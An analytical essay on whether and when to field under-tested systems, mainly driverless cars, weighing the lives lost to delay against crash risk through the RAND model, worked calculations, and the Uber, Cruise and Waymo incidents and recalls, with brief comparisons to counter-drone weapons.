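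Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports changes to which lawyers handle the legal reviews, but reports none to the interim approvals. It is too early to know how well those approvals work. In April, the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating how the services apply the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone equipment (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026), but that was five months before the memorandum.

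The U.S. Army has an older process for releasing equipment early. It normally checks that equipment is safe, suitable for operations and supportable before issuing it to users, according to *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer*. A 2002 Army policy on interim releases required the developer to work through a "get-well plan" listing every condition preventing a fuller release. The developer also had to sign a statement comparing the equipment's capabilities with the requirements, so that the unit receiving it could judge the consequences of any differences. The policy shows that an army can speed up fielding and still make the developer document the equipment's shortcomings, but it doesn't show how often developers completed their plans.

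### Who takes the risk

Conditional fielding is an experiment on people, because officials expose them to a system without knowing how dangerous it is and then count the injuries. In a medical trial, participants normally have to agree beforehand and can leave at any time. A robotaxi company can offer a similar choice to its passengers, but not to everyone else on the road.

The company should tell passengers in plain terms that the tests might not have ruled out an injury rate five times that of human drivers, as in the example above. Passengers can't learn this just by seeing that the pod has no driver or steering wheel. Their consent also means less if they have no other way to get home.

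Pedestrians and other drivers can't opt out of a limited deployment. Zoox must publish maps of where its pods operate, which helps fire chiefs, but people who live on those streets will encounter the pods anyway. Regulators can't ask everyone affected for consent, so they have to rely on public comments and decisions by elected local officials. These are imperfect substitutes because a majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

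You could reply that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either. We even let learners onto public roads, although they are probably more dangerous than the average driver. I think this reply is partly right.

A learner driver poses a modest risk, usually has a supervisor in the next seat, and is part of a system that benefits nearly everyone by letting people learn to drive. If a robotaxi's plausible risk were equally modest, its company wouldn't need anything close to individual consent. The case is harder when the upper bound on the risk is several times the human rate and the company tests mainly in two or three cities. Residents there bear the early risk, while much of the benefit may go to the company and to later passengers elsewhere. Those residents would also be the first to benefit if the cars turned out to be safer.

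Compensation can reduce this unfairness. The company should pay for the injuries its cars cause without making victims prove that the software was defective, because the company holds most of the evidence and the victims never chose to take part. This would also give the company a reason to be careful. If a serious injury costs $1 million on average, the company would pay 20 cents a mile for a fleet that is as safe as human drivers and 50 cents a mile for one that is 2.5 times as dangerous. But compensation can't bring back people who are killed, so it's still necessary to limit the harm in advance.

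Officials also need to be able to reverse their decision. NHTSA's power to stop every pod helps, and so does its ban on selling them to the public, since a company can more easily retrieve vehicles it owns. Withdrawal is much harder if a city has cut the bus routes that robotaxis replaced. For the same reason, an army that fields a new counter-drone weapon under an interim approval should keep the old one until testing is complete.

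Soldiers are in a different position because they take risks under orders. The Army's signed statement of shortcomings went to the receiving command, so the commander could make an informed choice, but the soldiers couldn't refuse. They should still know what the equipment does badly, partly because they can sometimes work around a known fault. Many would choose an unproven jammer over none if drones were attacking them, so a rule that always made them wait for complete testing wouldn't serve their interests either.

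Civilians have the least protection. The agencies haven't published the text of their November agreement, so airline passengers can't find out what jamming risks the government has accepted for them. People living near a battlefield are even less protected. They can't comment on a foreign army's approval, they may have no way to claim compensation, and their injuries might not be counted accurately enough to trigger a withdrawal. An army should therefore demand stronger evidence before fielding a weapon that could attack people than a regulator demands for a driverless taxi. If it fields such a weapon early, it should start where a mistake is least likely to hit a civilian, such as against incoming drones over empty sea.

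## What delay costs for automated vehicles

Conditional fielding exposes people to a system that might injure them. The main argument for accepting that risk is that delay also harms people. The cost of delay is the harm that a system would have prevented during the time spent on further testing or repair. Researchers can only estimate it with a model, because nobody can identify the individual victims. If a drunk driver kills a cyclist tonight, for example, no investigator can show that a driverless car would otherwise have made the trip.

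The best-known estimate for cars is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. A year earlier, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had argued that it seemed sensible to allow driverless cars on American roads once they were safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves tried to work out how many people would die if regulators waited for cars safer than that.

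### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves compared three rules under which regulators would admit driverless cars to general use once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. For each rule, they used a model to estimate yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs that a user must supply because the model doesn't predict them. These include how much people would drive without driverless cars, how much safer ordinary cars will become, and when and how widely driverless cars will spread. The user must also specify whether driverless cars will make people travel more, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade the ones already sold.

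Nobody knew the right values, so the researchers tried 500 scenarios. In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all conditions and roughly as many in the rest. In the long term, it saved more under every combination they explored, and in many cases more than half a million more, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

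The agreement among the 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they aren't observations and can all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer than a human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection, so sales don't begin until 2040. The cars then catch on faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

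### Which assumptions matter most

A simplified version of this comparison shows where the difference comes from. If human drivers would kill a constant 37,000 people a year, roughly the 2016 figure, and adoption and improvement are both linear, launching early saves 777,000 lives and waiting saves 400,000. These totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel grows in RAND's version, but the ratio is about the same.

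| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 if sales start in 2020 at 10% safer | Lives saved by 2070 if sales wait for 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Early cars are 90% safer by 2035; waiting lasts until 2040 | 777,000 | 400,000 |
| Early cars never improve | 89,000 | 400,000 |
| Waiting lasts only until 2035 | 777,000 | 533,000 |
| Waiting lasts only until 2026 | 777,000 | 773,000 |

The second row reverses RAND's finding. A fleet that stayed 10% safer for 50 years would save less than a quarter as many lives as waiting would. To match waiting, a fleet that never improved would have to be 45% safer from the first day.

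The early policy saves more lives only if the cars get much better after launch. Kalra and Groves assumed that they would, because driving software improves with experience and a larger fleet gains it faster. Kalra told KJZZ (2017) that a huge share of the lives saved comes from reaching the 90% level years earlier.

In the simplified version, that faster learning explains about a third of the gap. If developers could reach 90% by 2035 whether or not the public was using the cars, as in the third row, launching early would still save 244,000 more lives. Most of this advantage comes about because buyers take decades to replace their cars, so starting sales later also delays the years when most cars on the road are safe ones. A taxi company can replace its fleet much faster than millions of private owners can, so waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths than in the model.

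The last row shows that waiting would do no harm only if developers could get from 10% to 90% in about six years without widespread use. Kalra and Groves thought such progress implausible. They may be right, but the model can't test that engineering judgement.

During the research, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and he had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the report. Other researchers can change the inputs and see how the results change, which is a better safeguard than RAND's assurance.

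### The cost of one year

A simpler calculation gives the cost of a single year's delay:

lives lost = share of miles × total miles × human death rate × safety gain

The share is the fraction of all driving that year that the delayed cars would have done. The safety gain is the fraction of deaths on those miles that they would have prevented.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts American road deaths that year at 36,640. At the official rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, Americans drove about 3.33 trillion miles. If driverless cars would have driven 10% of those miles and were 10% safer, then

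lives lost = 0.10 × 3.33 trillion × (1.10 / 100 million) × 0.10 ≈ 366

| Share of miles | 10% safer | 50% safer | 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 183 | 293 |
| 10% | 366 | 1,832 | 2,931 |
| 50% | 1,832 | 9,160 | 14,656 |

For comparison, NHTSA recently postponed by two years a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the agency had estimated the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully phased in. Anyone who objects to delaying a slightly safer driverless car should be at least as worried about this delay, since automatic braking doesn't require anyone to trust a new kind of driver.

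Today's fleets are tiny compared with those in the table. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, or 0.006% of the national total. Average human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars prevent 80% of them, stopping the service for a year would lead to about two more deaths.

Advocates use very different numbers. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2025), Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who campaigns for driverless cars, compared American road deaths to losing a plane carrying more than 100 people every day. The death toll is right, but a day's delay causes that many deaths only if driverless cars could replace every human driver at once and never kill anybody.

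Still, a year's delay could lead to far more than two deaths if it postponed everything that came afterwards. Suppose driverless cars will eventually drive 80% of all miles and be 90% safer than people. If every stage of the transition happens a year late, the country loses one full year at the final level of safety. Based on the 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, that would mean about 26,000 more deaths (36,640 × 0.8 × 0.9).

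The harm a delay does therefore depends mostly on what it holds up. A national ban might push back the whole transition, but a six-month repair to one company's car almost certainly wouldn't, because its competitors would keep working and the company could use the time to build more cars. People who argue about delay often treat holding up a single permit as if it would do as much harm as a national ban.

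### The case from current fleet data

Kalra and Groves had to make assumptions about the safety of cars that didn't exist yet, but advocates can now cite data from a real fleet. In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, urging governments to clear the way for driverless cars. The letter cites a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, which found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same streets, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026).

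In the letter, the doctors ask governments to encourage deployment where the data support it and to make every company report standardised safety data. This is a smaller request than Slotkin's plane comparison might suggest. They also object to efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts and several other places. Blocking a proven service from a whole state is harder to defend than making an unproven company finish its tests.

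But Waymo's employees wrote the study, and it covers only one company. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who led the Michigan tests of Autoware, said he didn't have enough information to judge whether Waymo's cars are safer than people, partly because the company controls what it releases. Waymo disputes this and points to the crash and location data it publishes. Liu was still "quite confident" that driverless trips will eventually prove significantly safer.

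He also noted that Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This affects two terms in the formula, because the human death rate on those streets may differ from the national rate, and the safety gain measured there may not carry over to a rural highway. Waymo also hasn't yet driven far enough to measure the reduction in deaths separately, and it may not equal the 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

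The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* argues the opposite, that Waymo's record probably understates the lives driverless cars could save, because other drivers caused most of its crashes. This is partly right. If reckless human drivers keep hitting Waymos, those crashes should become rarer as driverless cars replace those drivers, so the safety gain per mile could rise as driverless cars account for a larger share of miles driven. But a crash can be another driver's fault and still be avoidable, as when a robotaxi has time to stop for a car running a red light but doesn't.

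### If the car might be more dangerous

The formula treats the safety gain as known. In practice, a regulator might think that a car is 10% safer than a human driver while admitting that it could be 50% more dangerous. If q is the chance that it is more dangerous, the expected change in deaths, as a fraction of the human toll on the same miles, is

0.5q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.6q − 0.1

This is positive when q is more than one in six, which means early use is expected to kill more people than it saves, even though the car is probably safer. If q is one in ten, the expected gain is 4% rather than 10%, and the number of lives lost to a year's delay, at a 10% share of miles, drops from 366 to about 147.

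When the expected improvement is large, early use can be justified despite much more doubt. If a car is either 80% safer or 50% more dangerous, early use saves lives on average as long as the chance that it is more dangerous is below 62%. Waymo's record therefore supports deployment more strongly than the 10% rule does, even if the true figure is uncertain. It gives much weaker support to a company whose cars have barely driven without a human at the wheel.

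Kalra acknowledged that researchers had yet to work out how to tell, before a car was widely used, whether it had reached a given level of safety. This is a serious problem for the 10% rule. Even over 275 million miles, a car 10% safer than human drivers would be involved in 2.7 deaths on average and a car 50% more dangerous in 4.5, a difference that chance could easily hide.

If close monitoring let the regulator stop a dangerous fleet after a quarter of the year, while a safe one ran for the full year, the break-even chance of the fleet being dangerous would rise from one in six to about 44%. But a small fleet would rarely injure enough people to reveal the danger that quickly.

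### Learning under supervision

A company may not need to remove the driver to gain experience. A car with a trained safety driver encounters the same pedestrians and records the same mistakes, and the driver can often intervene before a mistake hurts anyone. Developers can also replay those mistakes in simulation thousands of times. If the software improves nearly as fast with safety drivers as without them, much of RAND's reason for launching early no longer applies.

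RAND argues that fleets with safety drivers are small, so their software improves slowly. They are small partly because supervision is expensive. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles per hour, supervision adds $2 a mile, or $400 million a year for a fleet the size of Waymo's. If that fleet ran unsupervised and were 50% more dangerous than human drivers, it would cause about one more death a year than they would. A regulator could probably save more lives by spending the $400 million on safer roads.

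The calculation looks very different for a new car whose death rate might be 20 or 50 times that of human drivers. A few million supervised miles are a small burden by comparison and can expose the worst faults. This supports removing safety drivers in stages as the evidence improves, rather than launching at once or supervising every car for decades.

More driving doesn't guarantee safer software either. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety records after major updates. Waymo says it tests every major update rigorously. Missy Cummings, a safety engineer at George Mason University, has warned that driverless cars might replace human driving errors with "human coding errors", according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*. The model allows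 for slow improvement, but a company that keeps breaking one thing while fixing another might not improve at all.

Cummings also argues that a safety claim should include information about the remote staff who help the cars. A company with 1,000 cars might give each one a lot of human attention, then spread its staff more thinly as the fleet grows. The safety gain measured at the start would then overstate the gain from the larger fleet. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practice. That is reassuring about the present service, but it doesn't show how much the cars depend on it.

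### The danger of a backlash

Early fleets are too small to have much direct effect on road deaths, good or bad. A single shocking crash could matter more if it turned the public against the technology. Kalra herself warned that a major backlash, even against a relatively safe car, could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life.

Suppose launching a year sooner brings the whole transition forward by a year, but the backlash from a disaster would set it back by ten. The early launch is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a disaster by less than ten percentage points. A regulator who expects the backlash to delay the transition by only two years can accept an increase of up to 50 points.

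Experience so far suggests that a backlash can destroy a company without stopping its competitors. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. But by early 2026 Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten American cities, as Liu and colleagues note. One case can't show what would happen after a crash that killed a busload of children, or after a faulty update that caused 50 crashes in one evening.

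This argument is uncomfortable because it gives weight to reactions that may be unreasonable. If people mind ten deaths caused by software more than 100 caused by drunk drivers, a regulator who defers to them will let more people die. But the regulator can't ignore the reaction if it would lead legislators to ban the cars. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that making the cars behave acceptably helps earn the public's trust, so work on their behaviour may not be a delay.

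Because of this problem, Kalra and Groves did not recommend the 10% rule. They conclude that a standard requiring cars to be only slightly better than the average driver may be too permissive, that waiting for perfection may lead to too many deaths, and that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. Their headline finding about half a million lives is much better known than this conclusion.

### Which human driver?

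The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes drunk drivers. Of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024, 11,904 died in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, according to Potter. Excluding those deaths, the rate would have been about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.19. A car 10% safer than average would have had a death rate about 29% higher than that lower rate. This slightly overstates the gap, because the calculation still includes the miles driven by drunk drivers.

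Robotaxis have other advantages over the average car. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that it is unfair to compare a new vehicle full of safety features, driving slowly on good roads, with a fleet that includes 20-year-old cars in dangerous weather. Some of the apparent benefit of a computer driver may come from the vehicle's airbags and brakes, which a human driver could have too.

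Whether a driverless car saves lives depends on the trip it replaces. If it takes home somebody who would otherwise have driven drunk, it can save lives even if it drives slightly worse than a sober person. If it replaces a careful taxi driver in a new car, being 10% better than average may not be enough. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the trip has probably become more dangerous.

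A careful driver is the better benchmark, however, for deciding whether the machine's behaviour is acceptable. We don't excuse a sober motorist for running over a pedestrian just because drunk motorists do it more often. Koopman gives the example of a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Societies tolerate young drivers because there are relatively few of them and they mature, but one immature program might drive most of the cars in a city.

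The human benchmark also changes. NHTSA (2026) estimates that traffic deaths fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. A death rate 10% below the 2024 average would have been less than 3% below the 2025 average. A company that takes five years to prove that its cars are safer than an old human average may find that they are no longer safer than the current one.

### Injuries, extra driving and who bears the risk

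Counting only deaths leaves out most of the people hurt in crashes. The RAND model can count injuries instead, and more recent work has counted them using Waymo's data. Armaan Malhotra, Avery Nathens and colleagues forecast American traffic injuries over a decade under different rates of adoption. If driverless cars account for 1% of miles and halve the risk of injury, they would prevent more than 67,000 injuries, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. If they reach 10% of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%, they would prevent more than a million.

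The same formula gives a similar answer. If the cars' share climbs steadily to 10%, it averages 5% over the decade. With about 2.4 million injuries a year, an 80% reduction at that average share would avoid 960,000 injuries over the decade. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how fast the cars spread and whether Waymo's safety record holds elsewhere. Malhotra told Howe, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, that reaching the highest figure would take a "monumental effort" and that much of the data came from big cities.

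Extra driving can cancel some of the benefit of safer cars. If a car is 10% safer per mile, deaths rise once people use it for about 11% more miles than they would otherwise have driven. If it is 80% safer, they would have to drive five times as far. Koopman therefore wants to judge the whole transport system by deaths per person instead of deaths per mile. That measure would account for the danger of extra driving under the 10% rule, but not for the value of the extra trips, such as a blind man's visits to friends he couldn't reach before.

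Total road deaths can also fall without everyone becoming safer. Koopman imagines a city where robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrians face three times their present risk. If the same happened across the United States, road deaths would fall from about 40,000 a year to roughly 22,500, all of them pedestrians. The taxis would make people who could afford them safer by putting those who couldn't at greater risk.

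Koopman proposes several requirements, all of which a car must meet. It must be no worse overall than comparable human-driven cars, must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and must not behave in ways that would make a person lose their licence. He accepts that this may save somewhat fewer lives at first.

This is acceptable if the alternative is tripling the danger to pedestrians, but less so if the fleet would save 1,000 passengers and endanger five more cyclists. Much depends on how regulators interpret "substantially". The group requirement is also hard to check. Pedestrians made up fewer than one in five American road deaths in 2022, so testers would need nearly six times as many miles to rule out a given relative increase in pedestrian deaths as in all road deaths. Lower speeds near crossings would often be better than accepting the extra danger or banning the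 cars.

### Why the model doesn't excuse a failed test

The RAND model doesn't support approving a car that has failed its safety test, though people sometimes cite the harm from delay as a reason to do so. Each of the model's three policies sets a safety requirement, and the estimate of lives saved by the 10% rule assumes that the cars on sale are at least 10% safer. If a valid test shows that a car isn't, the estimate doesn't apply to it. A regulator persuaded by Kalra and Groves should choose a lower threshold before any company takes the test, then enforce it.

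Delaying a launch for an ordinary repair usually does little harm as well. Suppose the company with the dusk problem needs six months to fix its car before launching 100 taxis that would together drive 5 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over the 2.5 million miles the taxis would have driven in that time. Even if the repaired taxis never killed anybody, it would take about 36 such delays to cause one additional death.

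The case for delay weakens once a fleet is large. If cars that are 80% safer than human drivers already do 10% of the country's driving, parking them all for six months would lead to nearly 1,500 more deaths. A regulator who discovers the dusk problem at that stage should first check whether the 80% figure still holds. If it does, the company should slow the cars down or keep them off the road at dusk, repair the software as quickly as it safely can, and retest it against the original limit.

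## What fielding under-tested vehicles has cost

Companies have fielded self-driving cars that weren't ready for the conditions they met on public roads. The known harm is small compared with the yearly toll on American roads, partly because the fleets are small. But harm counts against early fielding only if more testing would have prevented it, so it matters whether the company skipped a test it could have run, ignored something it already knew, or met a problem that no reasonable test would have revealed.

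### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recorded what the software did almost second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

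The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car needed about 135 feet to stop within the software's braking limits, so it had more than enough room. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before briefly classifying her as a bicycle.

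Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road, and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber also hadn't given the software any way to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to step in if the danger was real. The operator got no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car couldn't avoid the woman, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only soften the collision. The car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently and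 hit her at about 39 mph.

If the car had started braking when the software predicted the collision, with the same maximum force but the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. She might still have died, but she would have been much more likely to survive.

The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona hadn't required Uber to apply for permission to test or submit any results.

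Uber knew about most of these dangers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained operators on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road, a hazard its software couldn't anticipate.

Uber also knew that operators used their phones. It caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Midway through that period, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's own might interfere with each other.

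The death can be traced mainly to a missing test. A test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a dark track would probably have exposed the fault in an evening. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test on a standard Volvo of the same model with the factory braking switched on, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Using one operator was closer to ignoring a known result, since Uber had already dismissed or retrained people for the behaviour that made a second operator useful.

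Supervised driving is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. A safety driver can prevent a crash only while she is watching the road, and people find it hard to keep watching when they rarely have to intervene.

### What Uber repaired

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later. The company didn't return to public roads until December 2018. A year after that, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

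The repairs closely matched the faults. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked immediately, even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber also switched the Volvo's emergency braking back on. It solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. Uber was able to do this within nine months, which makes the original decision to disable the emergency braking look worse.

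Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with its new software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because the engineers had spent months studying this one. Uber also reported that removing the delay hadn't caused more false alarms, but it had checked this only at speeds up to 25 mph, whereas the old software had been allowed to drive at 45 mph.

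### Cruise and the moments after a collision

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco failed in two separate ways. It hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet, as Liu and colleagues recount.

After a collision, a car has to stay where it is until it is clear that nobody is underneath. Testers can check that it does this by using a dummy on a track, but they might easily not think to, because a collision normally ends the test. Even the first part of the Michigan assessment that Liu and colleagues designed records only whether the car crashed in each case, so a car that hit the dummy and stopped would get the same mark as one that hit it and drove on.

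This failure was foreseeable, though less obviously so than a pedestrian crossing a road. Testers could easily have found it by letting each failed trial run for another 30 seconds.

### Waymo's record

Uber and Cruise ran small fleets for a short time. Waymo has driven far more miles without a human driver and has the best published record of any large robotaxi fleet. In their open letter, the doctors cited an 85% reduction in serious crashes. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which would be a 92% reduction.

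Waymo estimates that its cars had avoided 841 injuries over 271 million miles by June 2026, or about three per million miles. The estimate depends on Waymo's calculation of how many people human drivers would have injured, and Liu's doubts about the company's data apply here too. But even half that number would exceed the known injuries from all the failures described here.

Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses, and the company made its claim about pedestrians while announcing a recall to fix the problem. The claim can still be true, because children getting on and off buses are a tiny share of the pedestrians a robotaxi meets. A car could be very dangerous to them without much effect on its overall record.

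### Why the cars passed school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving past them while the arm was still out. The Austin school district reported that in one case a pupil was still crossing the road.

Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves two features that were each reasonable. The software had long moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car on.

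A test before the release could probably have caught this, but only if it continued after the car stopped for the stop arm. If testers had ended the trial there, the car would have passed. As with Cruise, the dangerous behaviour began after a tester might have stopped watching. Waymo did not test its software with Austin's buses until December, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

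Waymo's engineers repaired the fault quickly once they found it in October. The company decided on 30 October to send out a special update and had installed it in every car by 17 November. The cars kept carrying passengers in the meantime. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, so the cars drove up to five million miles with a known fault, though many got the update before 17 November.

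Waymo then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a public record of a safety defect and its remedy, and doesn't mean that cars go back to a garage. The manufacturer may already have installed the remedy, so a company's number of recalls is a poor guide to how dangerous its cars are now. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over software older than its November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

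### Whether the repair worked

The Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Some of the November violations may have happened before every car had the update, but that can't explain the violations in January, by which time the district's total had reached 24.

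One of those January cases had a different cause. On the morning of the 12th, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. The car messaged a remote assistant in Michigan to ask whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

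The car had stopped correctly. The fault was that Waymo let one assistant's mistake override the stop, and no update to the feature for yielding to buses could have prevented that. Waymo could have required a second assistant to confirm the answer, or kept the car still until the bus retracted its stop arm.

Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so the Waymo would have met a requirement to do only as well as the traffic around it. That is a good reason to use a careful driver as the standard instead.

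There may also have been other causes from the start. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before mid-September can't have come from the new release. According to Waymo's own chronology, its engineers were investigating an increased rate of such events in October, which suggests that some had happened before.

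In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most incidents had happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations cover only the violations that somebody records and the police pursue, and schools were closed for part of that time.

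Waymo could provide better evidence. It says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. If that means 3,000 a week, three weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass no more than about one bus in 3,000. A large fleet can test this kind of repair much faster than it can measure deaths, if the company checks every encounter and publishes the total.

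### Should the cars have stopped during school hours?

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. or from 3 to 7 p.m. NHTSA asked the company whether it had complied. The January violation happened at 7:55 a.m., so the cars were still running during those hours.

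It isn't obvious that Waymo should have agreed to pause, because pausing could also lead to injuries. Suppose Waymo drives 100,000 miles a week in Austin. The hours in question make up about a quarter of the week. If the cars really avoid three injuries per million miles, and people would otherwise have driven the same trips, then pausing would lead to about one extra injury every 13 weeks.

Austin was recording roughly one violation a week, so the pause would prevent more injuries than it caused only if at least one violation in 13 would have led to an injury. None of the 24 did, but 24 cases are too few to rule out an injury rate of up to 12% per violation. The true rate is probably much lower, because the cars could still detect and brake for children while passing a bus. But a child hit by a car is likely to suffer more than the average person injured in a crash.

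With numbers this close, I think a narrower restriction would have been better than either a full pause or normal service. Waymo could have kept its cars away from scheduled bus stops, or made them wait beside every stopped school bus until it drove off. That would have removed most of the danger and delayed passengers by a few minutes.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of the Waymo, according to NTSB findings summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

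Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. If the model is right, the car reacted very well.

But Waymo's comparison leaves out the choice of speed. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15 mph within the same distance. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at these times, including whether they obey speed limits.

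If there was a mistake here, it was probably in the requirement. The brakes worked, so more tests of them wouldn't have helped. A company that tests only how quickly its car reacts to a child won't find out that the car should have been going more slowly.

### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo responded differently to other faults. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected water that might be too deep on a 40 mph road, but slowed down and drove on. The same day, the company restricted service at times and places where cars might meet floods on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May. The restriction was sensible because the company knew which conditions were dangerous and could avoid most of them.

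Restriction worked less well on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six Waymos drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

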